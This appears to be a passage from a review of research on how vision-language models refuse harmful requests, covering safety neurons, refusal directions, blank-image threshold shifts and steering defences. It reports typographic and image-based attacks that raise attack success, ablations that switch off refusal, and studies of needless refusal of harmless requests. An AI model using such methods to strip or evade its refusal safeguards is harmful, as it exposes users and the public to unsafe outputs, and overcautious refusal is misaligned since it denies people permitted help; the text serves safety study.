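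The text neurons also help models refuse harmful pictures. Switching them off reduced these refusals in nine of the ten models, by 20 points on average. In the four models that refused harmful pictures most often (Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B), the effect was at least about as large as for typed requests. In these four models, harm in a picture seems to reach some of the neurons that respond to harmful text, so the claim that pictures have no route to refusal is too strong.

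The weaker claim, that pictures engage these neurons less than text does, fits the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without its text neurons, the model lost 72.0 of its 84.8 points of refusal for typed requests, but only 24.5 of 62.1 points for harmful pictures. Most of its refusals of pictures must therefore depend on something other than those neurons.

The low count of visual neurons doesn't show that this other mechanism is absent or weak. In Gemma-4-31B, the picture search found no neurons, yet switching off 123 text neurons lowered refusal of harmful pictures by 26.4 points. The search had missed neurons that matter for pictures, perhaps because it tests them one at a time and each has too little effect alone. The pictures in the search also came from different sources than those in the final test, which may explain part of the mismatch.

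The comparison of the two ablations is also uneven. In the eight models with visual neurons, the text set had about 9 to 105 times as many neurons as the visual set, so switching it off should have a larger effect. Comparing the visual neurons with an equally small group of the most important text neurons would show whether individual text neurons also have larger effects.

### Counting the directions

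A mechanism that is spread thinly over many neurons could escape a search for single neurons, so Li and colleagues also looked for directions in activation space. They used generalised eigenvalue decomposition, a method that ranks directions by how well they separate harmful inputs from safe ones. They then removed the top k directions from the activations at one layer:

h′ = h − [(h · v₁)v₁ + (h · v₂)v₂ + … + (h · vₖ)vₖ]

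If refusal depends on only a few directions, removing them should have nearly the full effect, and removing more should change little. For comparison, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows the change in refusal for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in percentage points.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Pictures | Pictures, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
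| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The effect on text levels off after about five directions, while the effect on pictures keeps growing up to 50. Li and colleagues conclude that text safety occupies about five directions and visual safety at least 50. Three other Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Across the four models, increasing the number of directions from five to 50 added 9 to 35 points to the effect on pictures but only 1 to 5 points to the effect on text.

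The text half of this comparison is weak. Removing up to 100 directions never had an effect more than five points larger than removing random ones. An effect this small may level off because the test barely affected refusal, not because refusal needs so few directions. Arditi and colleagues largely stopped text models from refusing by removing a single direction, but they removed it at every layer. Removing directions at only one layer allows later layers to restore the signal. The results for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking give better support, since removing five directions reduced its refusals of text by 48 points and removing 50 reduced them by 52. But the model refused too few pictures for a comparison, and Li and colleagues report results for random directions only for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

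The random directions also weaken the figure of 50 for pictures. Removing more random directions reduces refusal too, so some of the growth in the effect comes from general disturbance. With their effect subtracted, the first direction accounts for 25 points and all 50 for 28, so most of the effect on pictures beyond chance in this model comes from one direction. The effect on pictures looks more spread out in the other three models, but they have no random controls, so it isn't clear how much of the growth is specific to safety.

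Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the complexity of visual safety from the complexity of visual information in general. Pictures vary in colour, layout and style as well as content, so separating any two groups of pictures may take more directions than separating two groups of sentences. Repeating the test with a harmless distinction, such as indoor versus outdoor scenes, would help show whether the result has anything to do with safety.

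### Why drawn words trigger more refusal than pictures

With the neutral instruction, all ten models refused words drawn in an image more often than harmful pictures. The gap was 31 points in InternVL3.5-8B and 51 points in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model reading the words, which triggers the refusal it learned from typed text.

A drawn request also contains more information than a picture, because it states exactly what the user wants, while the picture shows only a related scene and may leave the harm unclear. The models may therefore refuse drawn words more often because the harm is explicit rather than because it is in words. Drawing a plain description of the scene instead of the request would separate the two explanations. If models refused the drawn description no more often than the picture, the format would not explain the difference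 in refusals.

VLMs still refuse harmful requests less reliably when the words are drawn in an image than when they are typed. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gave three reasoning VLMs a simple safety instruction and then 100 harmful requests in each form. From typed to drawn requests, attack success rose from 2.0% to 21.0% in MiMo-VL-7B-RL, from 25.3% to 39.2% in R1-OneVision, and from 0% to 51.5% in LLaVA-CoT. These gaps suggest that refusal depends partly on how the words reach the model.

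One possible reason for the difference is that models read drawn text poorly. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which compares answers to typed and drawn questions on general tasks, found that clean, large lettering nearly closed the gap in accuracy for a strong model. The gap averaged 3.1 points but rose to 7.7 for very small text and 9.2 for brush-style handwriting. *Text2VLM* (2025) found that open VLMs often struggled with drawn text but were still less safe with drawn requests than with typed ones.

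But misreading alone can't explain a successful attack. A model that gives the harmful answer must have read enough of the request to follow it, so the failure has to come after reading. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) offers a possible explanation from ordinary tasks. It analysed more than 5,000 errors on questions presented as images and attributed most of the performance gap to models reasoning less, not to failures of perception or knowledge. If the same happens with harmful requests, a model could read an instruction correctly but think less about whether to comply.

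### When the question gives away the picture

Many benchmarks can't show whether a model responds to harm in pictures, because the typed question repeats the harm. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this visual safety information leakage. For example, a picture of gambling may come with a question about setting up an online gambling site. A model can refuse that question from the text alone.

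They define leakage with a safety judge J, a model that labels an input safe or unsafe. An unsafe pair of text T and image I has leakage if the judge gives the text alone the same label:

J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

On four benchmarks, the share of pairs that the judge labelled unsafe differed by at most one percentage point from the share that it also labelled unsafe from the text alone. On VLSafe, for instance, the shares were 91.35% and 91.08%.

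Leakage can make a defence appear to solve a visual problem. After Hu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only safety examples, its share of safe replies on VLSafe rose from 25.3% to 99.6%, close to the best result from training on both images and text.

To remove the leakage, they built a benchmark of 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question looks harmless and the danger is clear only from the image. They had language models write harmful questions about dangerous scenes and objects, then had GPT-4o reword each question to hide the danger but keep the meaning. The images came from existing collections or an image generator. GPT-4o and then the researchers removed pairs that didn't match or weren't harmful.

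If both refusals and adequate warnings count as safe, LLaVA-1.5-7B replied safely to only 6.6% of these pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B to 13.8% and the closed model GPT-4o to 21.4%. A newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did better, giving unsafe replies to 34.1% of the pairs in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026), although that paper used a different judge.

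The low scores fit the view that refusal responds to text, but two further results complicate it. In the first, the text-only safety training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe replies on the new benchmark to only 14.0%, compared with 21.3% for similar training with images. But it raised Qwen2-VL-7B's share from 13.8% to 67.4%, not far below the 78.4% achieved with images. In Qwen2-VL-7B, then, safety training on text alone also worked on harm shown only in the picture, although most of the gain was in warnings, not refusals.

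The other test replaced the pictures with captions in a subset of 200 pairs. Safe replies rose only from 16.0% to 22.5% for Qwen2-VL-7B and fell from 17.0% to 11.5% for InternVL2.5-8B. The captions should have made both models much safer if they had failed because they respond only to harm in text. The captions may have left out the dangerous detail. If they didn't, these models have trouble connecting a harmless question with a dangerous context, whether in a picture or in words.

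In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) asked 17 open and closed models to label pairs of images and text as safe, borderline or unsafe, and found the same difficulty. Accuracy was around 90% when the image and the text were each unsafe, but dropped to between 20% and 55% when both were safe alone and unsafe only together. In about a third of the errors on such joint judgements, the model had labelled the image and the text correctly on their own.

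The same test provides evidence that an unsafe picture can affect a model's judgement even when the text is harmless. The models often labelled a pair too severely when the image was unsafe but the pair as a whole was not, as with a history question about a violent photograph. However, this was a labelling task, and a model that labels a pair unsafe might still answer the question in ordinary use.

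### Noticing the danger without refusing

A model could fail on leak-free questions because it doesn't recognise the danger, or because it recognises the danger and answers anyway. *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts* (Qu, Backes and Zhang, 2025) tested recognition and safety judgement separately, using 1,567 images of 75 unsafe concepts, such as hate symbols and assault. LLaVA-7B picked the right concept from four options for 93% of the images. When asked whether the images were acceptable in general settings, such as on social media, it gave the expected answer only 37% of the time. The model therefore usually recognised what an image showed without judging it unsafe.

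Xiao and colleagues found both kinds of failure in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They read 200 of its unsafe replies to requests that became harmful only in combination with the image. In 37%, the reply did not address the dangerous part of the picture at all. In the other 63%, the model responded to the dangerous part but raised no concern, for instance by identifying an object as a firearm and then giving general advice on swapping its parts.

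They also compared requests with the same unsafe picture and underlying aim but different wording. In both Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, openly harmful wording moved the activations much further towards refusal than innocent wording did. Because the picture was the same in each pair, this favours the view that refusal depends on explicit text, though openly harmful wording also makes the user's intention clearer.

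Their explanation is that the layers involved in refusal give too little attention to danger in pictures. Harmful words received 16.2% of the attention on text, while image tokens with a harmful meaning received only 3.0% of the attention on the image. These shares are hard to compare. A short prompt has few words, so one harmful word can easily get a large share, whereas an image may have hundreds of tokens. The comparison also used text examples that the model refused and picture examples that it answered. Comparing refused pictures with answered ones would better show whether attention to the dangerous part leads the model to refuse.

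## The view that any image can move the threshold for refusing, up or down

The explanations so far concern models that fail to refuse harmful requests. A model that became more lenient about everything would fail in the same way, but it would also refuse fewer harmless requests. Haoyu Zhang and colleagues tested for this in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* by attaching a plain white image to both kinds of request.

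The tests covered 17 open VLMs. Five of these have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers, so counting each mode separately gives 22 settings. The requests came from OR-Bench, a test of needless refusal. 655 requests are harmful, and 1,319 are harmless but sound risky, such as a question about inventing an online persona for a harmless prank. None mentions an image. Gemma-4-31B, which was not one of the tested models, classified each answer as a refusal or not.

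The blank image clearly changed how strict the model was in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in 10 and looser in 7. In 14 settings, refusal either clearly rose on both sets of requests or clearly fell on both. A second judge, Llama-3-70B, gave the same label to 95.3% of the answers and confirmed 16 of the 17 shifts.

| Setting | Harmless refused, text only | Harmless refused, blank image | Harmful refused, text only | Harmful refused, blank image | Threshold shift |
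|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 5.8% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% | +0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0% | 74.1% | 90.1% | 96.8% | +0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3% | 77.6% | 96.9% | 98.5% | +0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8% | 27.8% | 97.5% | 93.4% | −0.54 |
| LLaVA Mixed | 56.8% | 71.9% | 87.2% | 95.4% | +0.48 |
| LLaVA Clean | 20.9% | 4.8% | 61.8% | 29.3% | −0.85 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 23.8% | −0.29 |
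| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 22.9% | 3.0% | 90.7% | 71.0% | −0.95 |

Closely related models can move in opposite directions. The Instruct and Thinking editions of Qwen3-VL-8B refuse about equally often when requests are given as text, but the image makes one stricter and the other looser. The same is true of the Mixed and Clean versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which both come from VLGuard, a project on safety fine-tuning. InternVL3.5-8B became looser with its reasoning mode off and slightly stricter with it on, although the weights are the same. So architecture alone can't determine the direction. Training probably matters, since Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), whom Zhang and colleagues cite, found that a white image increased refusals after fine-tuning with VLGuard. But nobody has explained why a particular model becomes stricter or looser.

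### Sensitivity and threshold

The threshold shift in the table comes from signal detection theory, which here separates how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones from how readily it refuses. The theory treats each request as producing some pressure to refuse, and the model refuses when that pressure exceeds a fixed threshold. Harmful requests produce more pressure on average, but some harmless requests produce more than some harmful ones, so any threshold leads to some mistakes.

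With H for the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F for the share of harmless ones:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two sets. The threshold is the position of the bar relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a lower threshold means more refusals. Zhang and colleagues reverse the sign when they report a shift, so a positive shift means the model refuses more.

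For the Clean version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the calculation runs as follows.

| | Text only | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, H | 61.8% | 29.3% |
| z(H) | 0.30 | −0.54 |
| Harmless requests refused, F | 20.9% | 4.8% |
| z(F) | −0.81 | −1.66 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Threshold, c | 0.25 | 1.10 |

The shift is 0.25 − 1.10 = −0.85. With the image, the model refused less than half as many harmful requests, but its refusals separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they did without it.

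Refusals of harmful requests fell from 61.8% to 29.3%, but that figure alone does not show whether the threshold or the sensitivity changed. If refusals of harmless requests had stayed at 20.9%, sensitivity would have dropped from 1.11 to about 0.27, and the model would barely have been able to tell the two kinds of request apart. Pixtral-12B comes close to this case. With the blank image, it refused half as many harmful requests but slightly more harmless ones, and its sensitivity fell by 0.75.

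Pixtral is unusual, though. The threshold changed more than sensitivity did in 16 of the 22 settings. Across all 22, sensitivity did not clearly change in 11, fell in 8 and rose in 3.

System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, also move the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same calculation to 13 language models. The average threshold was 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering, a difference of 0.25. Making the prompts more explicit lowered the threshold further without reliably changing sensitivity. The blank image moved the threshold by 0.42 on average, ignoring direction, so it can have a larger effect than an instruction about refusing. This comparison is rough because the models and requests differ.

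Both measures describe the model's behaviour, not what it recognises. Gupta and Tanwisuth give this warning about sensitivity, but it applies equally to the threshold. If the image lowered the refusal signal by 0.85 units for every request and left the threshold unchanged, LLaVA's refusal rates would be the same as if the threshold had risen by 0.85. A higher measured threshold is therefore compatible with an image that weakens the refusal signal for all requests. It's harder to reconcile with an image that hides harm specifically, because that should bring the signal for harmful requests closer to the signal for harmless ones and reduce sensitivity.

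### Photographs, image size and filler text

The shift could be specific to a blank white image, or it could come from the longer input. Zhang and colleagues tested the first possibility by replacing the blank image with photographs. Across the 22 settings, the shift from the blank image had a correlation of 0.97 with the shift from one fixed photograph and 0.93 with the shift from a rotation of 20 everyday photographs. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct was one exception. Its shift was +0.64 with the blank image and +0.12 with the 20 photographs, so the content of a picture can matter.

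The size and number of images made less difference. In 15 settings with a clear shift and further tests, smaller, larger and multiple blank images all moved the threshold in the same direction as the original image. Where a smaller image was available, it usually produced at least 77% of the full shift. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a blank image of 194 tokens had as large an effect as one of 3,074 tokens.

To test whether length explained the shift, the researchers replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same number of tokens. In 9 of those 15 settings, the filler moved the threshold much less than the image did, and in 2 it moved the threshold in the opposite direction. In the other 4 (Gemma-3-12B, both modes of InternVL3.5-8B, and MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off), the filler had about as much effect as the image or more, so the shift can't safely be attributed to the image. Putting the filler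 after the request, where the image had been, gave much the same result in most models.

None of the photographs was harmful, so these controls don't show that a harmful picture has the same effect as an empty one. Yin and colleagues found that harmless and attack images move activations in similar directions. They suggest that the direction reflects the presence of an image and the distance reflects how strong the image's effect is. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack images moved the activations further. But across their five models, position along the direction separated attack images from harmless ones only weakly. A random attack image ranked higher than a random harmless one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

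### Where the blank image acts

Zhang and colleagues ran four tests to find where the blank image has its effect. The simplest looks at prompts where the image comes after the request. Tokens attend only to earlier positions, so the activations at the request's tokens are identical with and without the image, in every layer. Refusal still shifted clearly in 14 of the 19 settings that used this order, so the image can shift refusal without changing how the model encodes the words of the request.

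The image must then act through the positions that follow it. To check this, the researchers left the image tokens in the input but blocked all later positions from attending to them.

| Model and requests | Refused, text only | Refused, blank image | Refused, image blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
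| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking moved refusal back towards its text-only level in four of the five models. The evidence for Kimi-VL, which was tested on only 100 requests, was too weak to support a conclusion. In MiMo-VL and Qwen3-VL-8B, the image comes after the request, and no information from it can reach the answer once attention is blocked. Yet refusal of harmless requests stayed about 9 or 10 points above its text-only level. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from the later tokens having shifted positions, or from the blocking itself. In the LLaVA models, the image comes first, so the test can't distinguish whether the image changes how the model interprets the request or changes its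 final decision.

The third test measured the refusal signal at the last input token, before the model had written anything. Zhang and colleagues used text-only requests to estimate how the signal relates to refusal, then predicted how much refusal should change with the image. On harmless requests, the predicted change was 81% of the observed change in LLaVA Clean and 56% in Qwen3-VL-8B. In MiMo-VL, the signal moved in the right direction but predicted about twice the actual drop in refusal. The signal hardly moved in Kimi-VL and LLaVA Mixed, even though both became stricter, so either the image works through something else in these models or a signal fitted to text misses its effect.

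The last test was an intervention, run only on Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers averaged the change that the blank image made to the activation at the last input token of layer 18, the middle of the network, and added this average to the model's activations on text-only requests.

| Condition | Refused, out of 100 harmless requests |
|---|---|
| Text only | 44 |
| Text only, image's change added | 65 |
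| Text only, random change of the same size added | 39 |
| Blank image | 81 |
| Blank image, image's change removed | 64 |
| Blank image, random change of the same size removed | 79 |

The image added 37 refusals. Adding the average change it caused at one position in one layer to text-only requests produced 21 of them, and removing that change from requests with images eliminated 17. This one change therefore reproduces about half of the effect, and a random change does not. This is good causal evidence that the image can increase refusal through the model's final state. It is weaker evidence of how an image reduces refusal, because nobody ran the same test on a model that refused less when given an image.

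### An image component along the refusal direction

An image can also push activations towards refusal for reasons unrelated to harm. D'Incà and colleagues, who found that safe and unsafe images both lay close to a refusal direction learned from text, turned that finding into a defence called Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). It works at one layer, which they select using text data and their randomly coloured images:

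1. Subtract the average activation for the coloured images, as in their earlier analysis.
2. Measure how far the result points along the refusal direction. If it points the other way, leave the model alone.
3. Otherwise, push the activation towards refusal. The length of the push is the distance to the nearer of two averages, one for text requests that the model refused and one for those it answered.

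The researchers asked five models to describe safe and unsafe pictures, and ran MARS with and without the subtraction. The table gives refusal rates.

| Model | Safe pictures, no defence | Safe pictures, MARS without subtraction | Safe pictures, MARS | Unsafe pictures, no defence | Unsafe pictures, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 0.1% | 99.2% | 7.3% | 0.2% | 68.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5% | 63.9% | 10.3% | 11.2% | 70.4% |
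| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1% | 14.8% | 2.2% | 14.2% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1% | 5.3% | 0.6% | 22.9% | 51.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 18.2% | 43.3% |

Without the subtraction, the defence caused refusals merely because a picture was present, most severely in Molmo2. Eight coloured images were enough to estimate the common component. MARS had little or no effect on general visual ability in four of the models, but Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

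These results support the idea of a general image effect, but they don't explain the blank-image shifts. The needless refusals appear only when the defence amplifies the image component, since the models refused at most 0.5% of safe pictures without the defence. The component's direction also doesn't reliably predict how an image affects refusal. Amplifying it made InternVL3.5-8B refuse most safe pictures, yet a blank image made the same model less likely to refuse when its reasoning mode was off. The studies used different tasks, with one asking for descriptions and the other attaching an image to an unrelated request.

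### Refusing to answer about a visible picture

*When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) studied needless refusal by changing the instruction instead of the image. Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision answered ordinary questions about pictures, first normally and then with an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. On VQA-v2, a standard set of such questions, the refusal rate rose from 0% to 32% in Qwen3-VL, from 0% to 13% in LLaVA and from 7% to 44% in Phi-3-Vision.

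One test of whether the models still used the picture was to replace it with a corrupted copy and measure how much the score of the reply's first token changed. The score changed even when the model abstained. But the first token of an abstention is often a word such as "Sorry", so this shows that the picture influences the refusal, not that the model has the correct answer available.

Their intervention tests availability more directly. While the model was following the cautious instruction, they subtracted the difference between its average activations for abstentions and for answers. In Qwen3-VL on VQA-v2, correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong ones from 5% to 10%, so most of the recovered answers were right. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30. The recovered answers there were no better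 than guesses, which suggests that some of the abstentions reflected real uncertainty.

Subtracting the direction had the most effect in the later layers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the same Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking attention to the image mattered in the first 27 of 36 layers and made no clear difference in the last nine. The two results are consistent if the model processes the image in the earlier layers and determines whether to answer in the later ones. But Gupta and Chakraborty used no harmful requests and no text-only comparison, and abstaining when an answer is doubtful may work differently from refusing a dangerous request. Their results show that a model's readiness to refuse can change while the image still influences its reply, but not that images cause such a change.

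### Whether refusal depends mainly on the text

Zhang and colleagues present their results as refuting Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends "primarily on the text query, not the image". The quotation omits the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to a set of harmful requests that most of the models refused. Li and colleagues repeat this restriction among their limitations. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests.

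Li and colleagues also drew their safe questions from a pool with a compliance rate above 95%. Refusal rates therefore start near 100% on the harmful set and near 0% on the safe one, where even a substantial shift is hard to see. If an image made a model stricter by 0.5 on the z scale, a refusal rate of 50% would rise to 69%, but a rate of 97% would rise only to about 99%, and a rate of 2% would rise to 6%. OR-Bench's harmless requests would show a shift more clearly because they sound risky, and models refused between 3.5% and 87.4% of them as text.

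Li and colleagues did include a blank image, so the same formulas can be applied to their refusal rates for the models both groups tested.

| Model | Shift calculated from Li and colleagues' rates | Shift reported by Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +0.35 | +0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning off | −0.02 | −0.26 |
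| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | −0.18 | −0.11 (not clear) |

The two largest shifts appear in both datasets. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the blank image raised refusals from 2.0% to 5.3% on Li and colleagues' safe questions and from 50.3% to 77.6% on OR-Bench. The second rise is much larger in percentage points, but the underlying shifts in the threshold are not very different. The small values in the other rows are unreliable. For Qwen3-VL-32B, for instance, refusals of safe questions changed by about one question in 472. The comparison for InternVL is also uncertain because Li and colleagues don't specify its reasoning mode.

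The text still has a larger influence than the image, even in Zhang and colleagues' data. Sensitivity measures how far refusal moves when a harmful request replaces a harmless one, and the threshold shift measures, on the same scale, how far it moves when a blank image is added. Sensitivity is larger than the shift in each of the 22 settings. It ranges from 0.94 to 2.54, while the largest shift in either direction is 0.95. The gap would probably be wider if the harmless requests didn't sound risky. Li and colleagues are therefore right that the text matters most, at least when it states the whole request. But if by "not the image" they mean that an image has no effect of its own, they are wrong, as their own figures for Qwen3-VL-2B show.

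### What shifts in both directions mean for suppression

The claim that images suppress refusal is false for VLMs in general. A blank image made models refuse more in 10 settings, had no clear effect in 5, and reduced refusals of harmful requests by 4 to 33 percentage points in 7. Those seven settings fit the narrower claim that images suppress refusal in some models. The drops somewhat overstate the danger, because Zhang and colleagues counted any answer that wasn't a refusal, without checking whether it contained harmful help.

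Even in those seven settings, the evidence mostly points to general leniency. Refusals of harmless requests also fell clearly in six of the seven. Sensitivity dropped by more than 0.3 in Pixtral-12B, InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL with reasoning off, as expected if the image made harmful requests look more like harmless ones. Sensitivity stayed about the same or rose in the other four.

The order of the prompt is another reason to doubt that a blank image hides the harm. In five of the seven looser settings, the image came after the request, so it couldn't have changed the activations at the end of the request, where text models carry their clearest signal of harmfulness. It could still have affected how later positions used that signal or judged the request again. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the model's judgement of harm changed.

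A threshold shift doesn't explain every failure, either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused fewer of Li and colleagues' harmful requests when they came with a harmful picture, but it also refused 18.6% of the safe questions, up from 3.5%. Applying the formulas to these rates gives a sensitivity of about 3.1 for text and 1.6 with the picture, and a slightly stricter threshold with the picture. The model had become worse at separating harmful requests from safe ones, not more lenient. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing any attack image with a blank one before attributing its effect to its content. Distinguishing a threshold shift from a loss of sensitivity also requires a set of harmless requests.

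If the blank-image effect works through safety neurons, adding a blank image should strengthen their push towards refusal in models such as Qwen3-VL-2B and weaken it in models such as LLaVA Clean. Zhang and colleagues measured whole activation vectors, not single neurons, so their tests do not show whether this happens.

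## Do images weaken the safety neurons themselves?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared how active a model's confirmed safety neurons are on the same harmful request with and without an image. That comparison would test directly whether images weaken these neurons. The existing evidence on single neurons comes from studies that switch neurons off or strengthen them, so it is only indirect evidence about suppression by images.

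### The missing measurement

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* comes closest to testing whether images weaken the safety neurons. It compares identical requests with and without an image, but it measures a refusal direction, to which many neurons each contribute a little. The signal along that direction could fall even if the confirmed safety neurons stayed as active as before. It could also hold steady if those neurons became less active and others made up for it.

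Li and colleagues have everything needed to measure whether images weaken the safety neurons: confirmed text safety neurons, their average activations on safe requests, and harmful requests tested under eight image conditions. They report how refusal changes when they ablate the neurons, but not how active the neurons are in each condition. They withheld the lists of neurons to prevent misuse, so other groups would have to repeat the whole search.

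With those materials, suppression of a single neuron could be expressed as a fraction, where a is the neuron's activation:

suppression = (a on the text request − a on the same request with an image) / (a on the text request − average a on safe requests)

A value of 0 means that the image did not change the neuron's activation, and 1 means that it moved the activation to its level for safe requests. For example, if the activation is 2.0 for the text request, 1.1 with the image and 0.5 for safe requests, suppression is (2.0 − 1.1)/(2.0 − 0.5), or 0.6. The fraction also works for a neuron that promotes refusal through negative activations, because the numerator and denominator both change sign. Researchers could test whether suppression accompanies safety failures by comparing its values for requests that the model refused as text but answered with the image and for requests that it refused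 both times.

The published ablations rule out the most extreme possibility, that images always move the text safety neurons to their benign level. If they did, setting the neurons to that level would change nothing when an image was present, and could reduce refusal only in the one condition without an image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of requests in that condition, so its average refusal rate over all eight conditions could fall by at most 90.7/8, or 11.3 points. It fell by 72.0 points. The drop exceeds the limit calculated this way in eight of the ten models.

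Images therefore don't silence these neurons in general. They could still weaken the neurons, or silence them on the minority of requests where an image turns a refusal into an answer. Those requests matter most to the suppression hypothesis, but an average over all requests can't isolate them.

### Neurons shared by text, images and audio

Yu and colleagues searched for safety neurons separately with text, images and audio, then masked each set of neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VITA-1.5, two models that accept all three input types. The table gives attack success rates. The random neurons in the table match the selected ones in number and layer.

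| Model | Input tested | No masking | Random neurons masked | Selected neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Text | 1.8% | 1.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Text and image | 29.7% | 33.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Text and audio | 23.2% | 24.4% | 49.0% |
| VITA | Text | 10.0% | 9.8% | 58.4% |
| VITA | Text and image | 33.7% | 32.8% | 51.4% |
| VITA | Text and audio | 22.0% | 23.0% | 52.6% |

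Both models rely on the selected neurons to refuse harmful requests, including those that come with an image. Most of the effect in the image test comes from neurons that appear on all three lists. Masking only these shared neurons raised attack success to 52.1% in Qwen2.5-Omni and 50.5% in VITA. These increases were 76% and 95% as large as those from masking the whole image list. Scores on a general test of text, image and audio understanding barely changed.

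Half of the requests in the image test come from a part of the benchmark where the harm is mainly in the text, so the test is less visual than it sounds. A more serious problem is that, in the search, Yu and colleagues put a written instruction before each harmful request but not before the benign ones. The instruction stated that the request was harmful and told the model to refuse. They added it because jailbreak requests often get past refusal, and left it out of the benign requests to avoid triggering refusal there.

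The text, image and audio searches therefore all included the same written warning, while the benign inputs did not. A neuron that responds to the warning would remain after the benign neurons were subtracted and would appear on all three lists, whatever the picture or recording contained. Masking shows that the shared neurons matter for refusal, but the search can't show how strongly harm in a picture activates them. Searching with pictures that the model refuses without extra instructions would avoid this problem.

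Yu and colleagues also tripled the shared neurons' activations while the model ran. The table shows attack success before and after this change, including results for a third model, MiniCPM-o-2.6.

| Model | Text | Text and image | Text and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.8% → 0.4% | 51.2% → 12.2% | 23.2% → 8.0% |
| VITA | 10.0% → 1.4% | 46.0% → 17.0% | 22.0% → 3.2% |
| MiniCPM | 10.4% → 8.2% | 59.4% → 29.4% | 60.2% → 8.2% |

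Refusals of harmless text requests that sound risky rose only slightly, from 41.3% to 42.0% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 20.0% to 23.0% in VITA. There was no matching test with harmless pictures.

Amplifying the safety neurons, like other ways of pushing a model towards refusal, doesn't show what caused the failure. Its benefit also isn't specific to images. In MiniCPM, the benefit was larger for audio than for images. In Qwen2.5-Omni, amplification reduced attack success on requests with video from 33.4% to 16.0%, although the search had used no video.

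A plot in the same work shows the importance scores of the shared neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni before and after safety fine-tuning. The scores start relatively low and rise after fine-tuning for text, audio and images. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to only 1.8% of the text requests, so low scores evidently didn't stop it from refusing. The plot isn't direct evidence of suppression, because it compares two versions of a model and doesn't show what happens to a request when an image is added.

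### Harm mainly in the image or mainly in the text

Shi and colleagues, whose paper was earlier titled *Precise Shield*, come closer to separating harm in pictures from harm in words. Their benchmark covers ten languages and divides requests into "image-dominant" and "text-dominant" by where most of the harm is. Every request has both an image and text, so even the text-dominant results can't show how the neurons behave without an image.

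They masked the safety neurons of Qwen3-VL-8B and averaged attack success over the ten languages.

| Where most of the harm is | No masking | Random neurons masked | Safety neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 30.7% | 26.1% | 51.2% |
| Text | 19.6% | 20.7% | 58.4% |

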